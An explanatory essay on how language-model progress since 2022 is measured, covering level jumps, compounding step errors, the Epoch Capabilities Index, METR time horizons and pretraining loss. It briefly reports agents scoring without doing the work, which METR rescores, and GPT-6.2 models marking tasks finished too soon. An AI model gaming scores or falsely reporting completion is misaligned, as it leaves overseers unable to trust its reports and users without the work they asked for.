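# Gradual and Sudden Progress in Language Models Since 2022: Getting Stuck, Changing Strategy and Using Tools

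## From ChatGPT to working agents: what "gradual" and "sudden" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The technology reached the general public through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). The first ChatGPT answered questions and drafted text. The leading models of late 2026 also carry out work, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

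Whether that improvement was steady or came in jumps depends partly on the meaning of "jump". A new model can raise a score once, change how fast scores rise from then on, or get past the last obstacle on a particular task. People call all three jumps, although they have different causes and support different forecasts.

### From predicting text to doing work

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. They then adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They measure how well the model predicts with the pretraining loss, the average of −ln(p) over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to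 the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and at one half the loss would be 0.69. Even a model that predicts well is not yet a good assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in books and on the web.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on a different objective. The model attempts a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For ChatGPT, the scores were based on people's judgements. OpenAI (2022) started with a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, and first trained it on conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will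 prefer, and used it to score the chatbot's attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the training had no source of truth, which made it hard to stop the model writing plausible but wrong answers. Scores are more reliable in mathematics and programming, where software can check a result or run the code.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It began as a trick users applied in their prompts. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison traces it to a May 2022 paper on asking models to "think step by step". The trick works because everything the model writes is added to its context, the text it can use at a given moment, so later steps can build on earlier results.

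In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one was failing. OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition against the logarithm of the computing power used, both in training and in thinking about each question. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots, so a release that looked sudden to the public was part of a gradual trend inside OpenAI.

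An agent is a model that software, called a scaffold, runs in a loop. The scaffold puts the task and the current state, such as the contents of a file or an error message, into the model's context. The model writes what to do next, which can include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a set of tests. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context as text, and the model writes again. This agent loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, or until time, money or context runs out.

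*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a flight. Given a page of search results, the agent has to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and choose a flight based on cost and travel time. Planning means deciding on these steps and their order, and execution means carrying them out. An agent with a perfect plan can still fail to execute it.

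Early agents managed very few steps. In *Agent models* (2025), a model without special training succeeded mainly on tasks that needed one or two actions. After training on sequences that alternated thoughts with actions, it was still fairly accurate on tasks that needed five.

### A short timeline

For models up to June 2026, these dates follow the release list of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

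- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models.
- 2025: coding agents, which edit files and run programs in an agent loop, come into wide use. New models that year include Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) and Claude Opus 4 (22 May), both from the company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August).
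- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.
- 30 September 2026: Google shows Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. It opens the model to everyone on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic announces two versions of one model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
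- 17 November 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

A list of landmark models makes progress look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI's list has well over a hundred models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between GPT-4 and o1, each a little ahead of the last. Dates are also less exact than they look. Gemini 4 Argon was first shown two weeks before its general release, and either date could be counted.

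### Level jumps, slope changes and threshold effects

Suppose a score has followed a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the number of points gained per year. A new kind of model arrives at time T. From then on the score follows

y = a + bt + J + c(t − T).

J is the level jump, a one-off rise above the earlier trend line, and c is the slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Either can be zero while the other is not. Suppose b, the earlier rate of progress, is 8 points a year. With J = 8 and c = 0, the score is one year ahead of the old trend on the first day and stays one year ahead. With J = 0 and c = 8, the score is still on the old trend on the first day, but after three years it is three years ahead, a larger gain than the jump produced.

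A threshold effect is a sudden rise in success on one task while the underlying ability rises smoothly. It happens because the task requires a minimum level of ability. When a model reaches that level, it can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, even if its ability is improving at a constant rate.

Older technologies provide clear examples of abrupt progress. The research group AI Impacts collected them in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with updates up to 2020) to judge how likely AI was to progress in the same way.

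- Land speed records had a slope change with hardly any level jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the rate of progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no record stood more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend across all the records. (Splitting the records into several shorter lines does produce some jumps, of 12 to 25 years.)
- The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was a level jump. On AI Impacts' usual assumptions she was some 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, and shipbuilders then took about forty years to surpass her.
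- Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had both. A compound discovered in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and progress went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.
- The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed record for the crossing 351 years ahead. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for over a decade, but none of that counted until one could fly far enough. That is a threshold effect.
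- Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

The evidence for language models is mixed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability. On three, the best fit showed a jump in scores with reasoning models, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, followed one straight line. On those tasks, models get five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The fourth measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

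The first score well above the earlier trend could reflect a one-time jump, the start of faster progress, or noise. We can only tell which after later releases, so confident judgments made in the week of a launch deserve little weight.

### Sizing a jump in years of earlier progress

Scores on different tests have different units, so "12 points" means little by itself. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts a jump into time:

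jump in years = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last score.

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure was at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

On a scale closer to that of language models, suppose a score has risen 8 points a year and then rises 12 points in six months. At the old rate, it would have risen 4 points in that time. The extra 8 points equal one year of earlier progress, and the formula gives the same result (12 ÷ 8 − 0.5 = 1).

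Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, the jump is zero if a company releases nothing for a year and then makes up exactly a year's expected progress in one launch, however dramatic the launch felt to users.

Estimating the earlier rate takes the most judgement. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly follow something else, and takes the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch it regards as one trend. After a burst of fast progress, it starts a new, faster trend only at the third point. These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose a quantity doubled from 5 to 10 last year and reaches 80 six months later. If growth is exponential, that is three doublings, or three years of progress in six months, so the jump is 2.5 years. If the trend is a straight line gaining 5 a year, the same rise is 14 years of progress,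 and the jump is 13.5 years. Similarly, the *Great Eastern*'s lead of about 400 years shrinks to 11 or 13 if one fits ship sizes with a curve that steepens towards a vertical line.

For that reason AI Impacts also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. It found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so the share among all trends is probably lower.

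AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off is of little use for language models. ChatGPT is four years old, so a jump one year ahead of the trend would equal a quarter of that period, yet be too small for AI Impacts to record. The short history also makes it hard to identify a well-established trend. AI Impacts had the same problem with AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012. It found no ten-year jump, but had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

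### Why small gains can finish much longer jobs

Getting stuck, changing strategy and using tools matter here because a long task multiplies small differences. Sinha and colleagues start from a deliberately simple case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is then

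H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

With s set at one half, the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to half | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 14 | 8% |
| 99% | 69 | 61% |
| 99.5% | 139 | 78% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 95% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do a job ten times as long. Measures of task length can therefore climb steeply while scores on short questions level off. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%. The last column also shows a threshold effect, since raising accuracy from 95% to 99% makes success on the 50-step task likely instead of rare.

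Self-correction, a model's repair of its own errors, has the same large effect. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes before they do damage. Fatal errors drop from one step in 100 to one in 200, and the agent moves down a row in the table, from 69 steps to 139, even though its accuracy on each step hasn't changed. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, it reaches 693 steps.

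Real models depart from the simple case, partly for the worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best of those tested without a chain of thought fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that models made more new errors as the number of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and they could also execute many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, executed more than 100. Unlike adding up numbers, a software project may include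 one step that is far harder than the rest, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular task length.

Agents get stuck at that one hard step. Some fall into a loop, repeating the same or nearly the same failed action. Others show fixation, taking different actions that all serve one wrong approach. Either way, extra time doesn't help. Suppose any given approach has a 30% chance of getting past an obstacle. An agent that tries three independent approaches has a 66% chance of getting past it (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), while one that repeats its first approach three times stays at 30%.

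Tools affect several of these quantities at once. A calculator or a search makes a step more reliable. Running code exposes mistakes that the model would otherwise have built on, and an agent has to detect a failure before it can change strategy.

The newest models still get stuck. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that, despite impressive benchmark results, early testers of GPT-6.2 saw the models get caught in unproductive loops and mark tasks as finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience of using the models could be better.

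## How progress is put on one scale, and what each scale distorts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It separates models only while they pass some of the tasks and fail others. Below that range every model scores about zero, and above it every model scores about 100%. Models improve so fast that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the leading models reach the top of the range, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. No single benchmark therefore covers the four years since ChatGPT. Three mathematics tests in its database show the problem:

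| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high), January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high), August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for an American mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains problems that are hard even for specialists. A chart of GSM8K alone would show progress ending in 2023, while a chart of FrontierMath alone would show almost no progress before late 2024.

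Researchers have three main ways around this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, the time horizon converts success into human working time, and pretraining loss uses no tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its standard form, the chance that model i passes item j is

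σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability overtakes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one item, so its version of the formula predicts a model's score on the benchmark and not its chance on a particular question.

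If ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. That is enough to join two tests. Suppose both have a discrimination of 1, and only model B has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
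| C | – | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, model A is at −1 and model B is at 2. B scored 27% on the hard test, which puts that test one unit above B, at 3. C is one unit above the hard test, at 4, so it is five units ahead of A, although the two never took the same test.

The real calculation fits all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to match the known scores as closely as possible. One version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Each model had results on fewer than eight benchmarks on average, so many comparisons between early and late models depend on intermediaries like B.

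The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 126, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable. It is harder to say whether a ten-point gain means the same everywhere on the scale. If the hard test in the example had a discrimination of 2, the same scores would put B half a unit below the test's difficulty and C half a unit above it, shrinking the gap between them from two units to one.

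Whether two gains count as equal also depends on the choice of curve as much as on the data. On the curve above, going from 50% to 73% is as big a step as going from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve, ½ + arctan(x) ÷ π, approaches its limits more slowly, and on that one the second step is nearly twice the first. The models on a test rank in the same order on either curve.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies ability, that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that scores vary with how people run the tests. Small differences in the index mean little. GPT-5 on its high setting beat GPT-5 on medium in both of the newer mathematics tests above, but its ECI was 0.4 points lower. The index is better at detecting large changes. In simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, although the simulations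 contained one abrupt change in the rate and real accelerations may be more gradual.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon's advantage over the ECI is that people understand its unit. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to about 30 hours. The tasks come from three collections: 66 very short software actions (SWAA), 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning (HCAST), and five machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench).

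METR first times people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)), not the ordinary average of two and a half.

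Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Long tasks are the worst affected, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Next, the agent attempts each task in six independent runs, up to a limit on time and tokens. The usual number of runs has varied, and one of METR's notes puts it at eight. Staff look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and rescore them. Each repeated run adds less information than the first, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again.

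The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is a task's human time, the model's chance of success is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h ÷ t)^β.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The curve through both points has β = 1 and a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours, because two hours is four times as long as 30 minutes and a quarter of eight hours. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes. For any success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). A flatter curve with β = 0.5 would leave the 50% horizon at two hours but reduce the 80% horizon to seven and a half minutes. In METR's original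 data, the 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two parameters, not measured separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out in a January note for METR (2026) that improving on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

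Kwa's note also corrects some common misreadings. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that people can safely delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon; Kwa estimates that this would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range.

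### How much depends on the choice of tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, in that they are self-contained and software can score nearly all of them. METR rates tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a mean of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Results in one field also don't carry over to another. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

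Even within software, changing the tasks changes the result. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks to version 1.0, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated growth since 2023 also became faster. The two versions share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so they can't serve as independent checks on each other.

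The problem is worst for the best models, because a model that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to half. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

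Alexander Barry examined that estimate in a March 2026 note for METR. He changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

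Barry tried other reasonable changes:

- Other curves shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Leaving out tasks that are publicly available cut Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems, of which there are only five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
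- Correcting for errors in the human times might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. In a list of uncertain lengths, the longest are often the overestimates.

Most of these changes give shorter 50% horizons for recent models, but the new estimates generally stay within the published intervals. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

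METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present its November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

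### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the two steps are equally hard, using all 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it.

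Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and followed close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase demands much more. The bent line also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight one on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The two lines gave almost the same results for the strongest models.

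METR had anticipated part of this. In January, Kwa recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks, but explained that METR had too few and wanted a method that was easy to follow. Barry tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model and found no improvement over a simple curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve to all the models together, which gave them far more data for estimating its shape.

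They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their ability scores, which don't use human time as the unit, reproduce METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling, so the chart may be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where the times on its axis are wrong. Longer tasks could include another flat stretch or a steep one, and nobody can tell which from the existing data.

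### The rate is firmer than the level

The human times are estimates too, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation with this uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

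An error that scales every human time by the same factor does not change how fast the horizons grow. Suppose three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours, and every human time should have been 2.3 times as long. The corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double from one model to the next.

ErnestScribbler also counted people's failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. When someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours, so ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa explained that METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler's correction works in the opposite direction to Barry's, and adding the two would not reliably give the true horizon.

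An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would also change the estimated rate of progress. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Kwa passed on a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most long tasks have no measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa stands by the long-run rate but not by any one model's horizon. When he wrote, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

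A reliable past rate doesn't determine future progress. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four statistical models to the same data, and they fit equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts each token of unseen text, on average, so it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people or on a set of test questions. It changes smoothly, and no model reaches a perfect score because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and adjusted for how each model splits it into tokens.

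Averaging the loss over every token can hide a large improvement on the one that matters most. Suppose a single token gives the final answer in a 200-token worked solution. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50% and predicts everything else as before, the average loss falls by only ln(50) ÷ 200, or about 0.02. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and phrasing across the whole text could lower it by more.

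Pretraining loss also misses improvements made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning favours successful attempts, which can look quite unlike the text used to measure the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model, so they have the same pretraining loss, yet Epoch AI lists V3 at 16% and R1 at 53% on OTIS Mock AIME. Extended thinking makes a similar difference within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% without it and 78% with it. Pretraining loss therefore measures one ingredient of progress well, but it cannot capture gains from a better strategy, a tool or a longer chain of thought.

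### Two scales, possibly one artefact

The argument that AI has "no good y-axis" applies to all of these measures. A higher score usually means a more capable model, but the size of the difference depends on the scale. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in the plain success rate. Steady gains in the success rate therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon, and the ECI's straight line and the time horizon's steep curve largely show the same progress on different scales. Treating hours as literal units of ability leads to odd conclusions, such as that Claude Opus 4.6's step from about five hours to about 12 was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

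The argument also casts doubt on the acceleration that both measures show since 2024. Many of the benchmarks that entered the ECI from 2024 on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their discrimination averages about 1.5 times that of earlier ones. METR's suite similarly shifts from very short SWAA tasks to longer HCAST ones. Because errors compound over many steps, the same small improvement in accuracy per step raises scores much more on the longer tasks. If models moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones around 2024, steady progress would have looked like acceleration on both scales.

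In principle the formulas correct for differences in discrimination, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. METR's fit assumes that all tasks discriminate equally. Nguyen and Fithian's model makes the same assumption, so its close match with METR's chart can't settle the question.

A real acceleration would look much the same. Epoch AI found the faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The newer tests also concentrate on these subjects, so agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The best check is a test whose tasks stay the same throughout. The set of unusual machine-learning tasks that showed no acceleration is one such test, but its early record is short, so that result is weak evidence too.

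## What the trend lines show since 2022

On most measures with a long enough record, language models have improved faster since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster early that year, but broad indices of ability show no change in trend at that point.

### Eight curves, judged by their predictions

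Epoch AI judged trend lines by how well they predicted scores not used in the fit, because a flexible curve can closely fit almost any set of past scores. For each of its four measures, it fitted a curve to the scores of models released up to a cutoff date and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff date.

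The analysis compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, and another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third could bend once, at the point that best fit the data. The other five could steepen over time, ranging from a curve only slightly steeper than a line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

The pair of lines did best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. In the formula for jumps and slopes given earlier, J and c were both positive, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times the slope for the others.

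Epoch AI also checked whether the choice of models could have produced this result. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI made one version of the data with a value filled in for every day between record-setting models. It made another with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The overall conclusion stayed the same.

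However, several of the steepening curves did almost as well as the pair of lines. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence for a speed-up in general than for a single speed-up at a definite moment. This matters for forecasts because a pair of lines implies that the new rate will hold, while an exponential curve implies that the rate will keep rising. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since nobody drawing trends in early 2024 knew reasoning models were about to arrive.

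The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made within a few months. They scaled up reinforcement learning, had models write out long chains of thought, and spent more computing power on each answer. Neither the label nor the trend lines can show how much each change contributed.

### The measure that kept to one line

The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line predicted its scores best.

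Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2's tight limits (five attempts and no outside tools) may be responsible. If that is right, some of the acceleration on other measures comes from models getting better at using many attempts and tools, which barely raises scores on WeirdML V2.

Alternatively, progress may have sped up only where developers aimed for it. The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. But software can also score the programming tasks in WeirdML V2, so easy checking alone can't explain why it is the exception. The cause would have to be the tight limits, the unfamiliar tasks or chance.

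Chance could well explain why WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If five models, evenly spaced over one year, set the early trend, and each score strays from the true line by about 3 points, the estimated rate has a standard error of almost 4 points a year. A true rate of 8 points a year could then easily be estimated as anything from 0 to 16, so a later doubling to 16 might go unnoticed. If the same five models were spread over four years, the standard error would be less than 1 point a year. A straight line fits the scores best so far, but this is weak evidence against an acceleration.

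### Time horizons double more often

In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. It was about 3.6 months in the update Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

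| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from one hour to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 21 months |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 13 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 11 months |

The yearly growth factor has tripled, from 3.3 to 10, while the number of doublings per year has not quite doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3. The slope on METR's logarithmic chart depends on the number of doublings per year, so "three times the growth" and "not quite twice as fast" can both describe the same data.

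The rows cover different periods and tasks, and METR warns against directly comparing the growth rates of the first two versions over the whole period. Figures from before version 1.1 avoid part of this problem. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 rate was thus roughly 50% faster than the historical rate before METR changed the tasks.

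Greenblatt had thought a larger jump was possible. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and completing pretraining runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and he had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that summer. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the version then in use. Very large increases in training had sped up progress without producing a very large jump.

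Half a year later forecasters erred in the other direction. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra had predicted 24. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five. At one doubling every 4.3 months, this increase of 1.26 doublings would have taken 5.4 months, so Opus 4.6 arrived about three months early. It was more than six months early by the older trend of one doubling every seven months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data can't rule out that most of the jump was measurement error.

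The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks also affects the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Models could therefore cross that range with little extra ability, which would have made progress look faster during that period. This can help to explain rapid growth in 2024, but not in 2026, because the leading models were well beyond that range by August 2025 and the doubling time has since become even shorter.

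### OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper proposes loss as a common measure that developers could use when agreeing safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own source code that it had kept out of the models' training.

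KIberblick lists some of the values. The last column converts them into the typical probability a model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |

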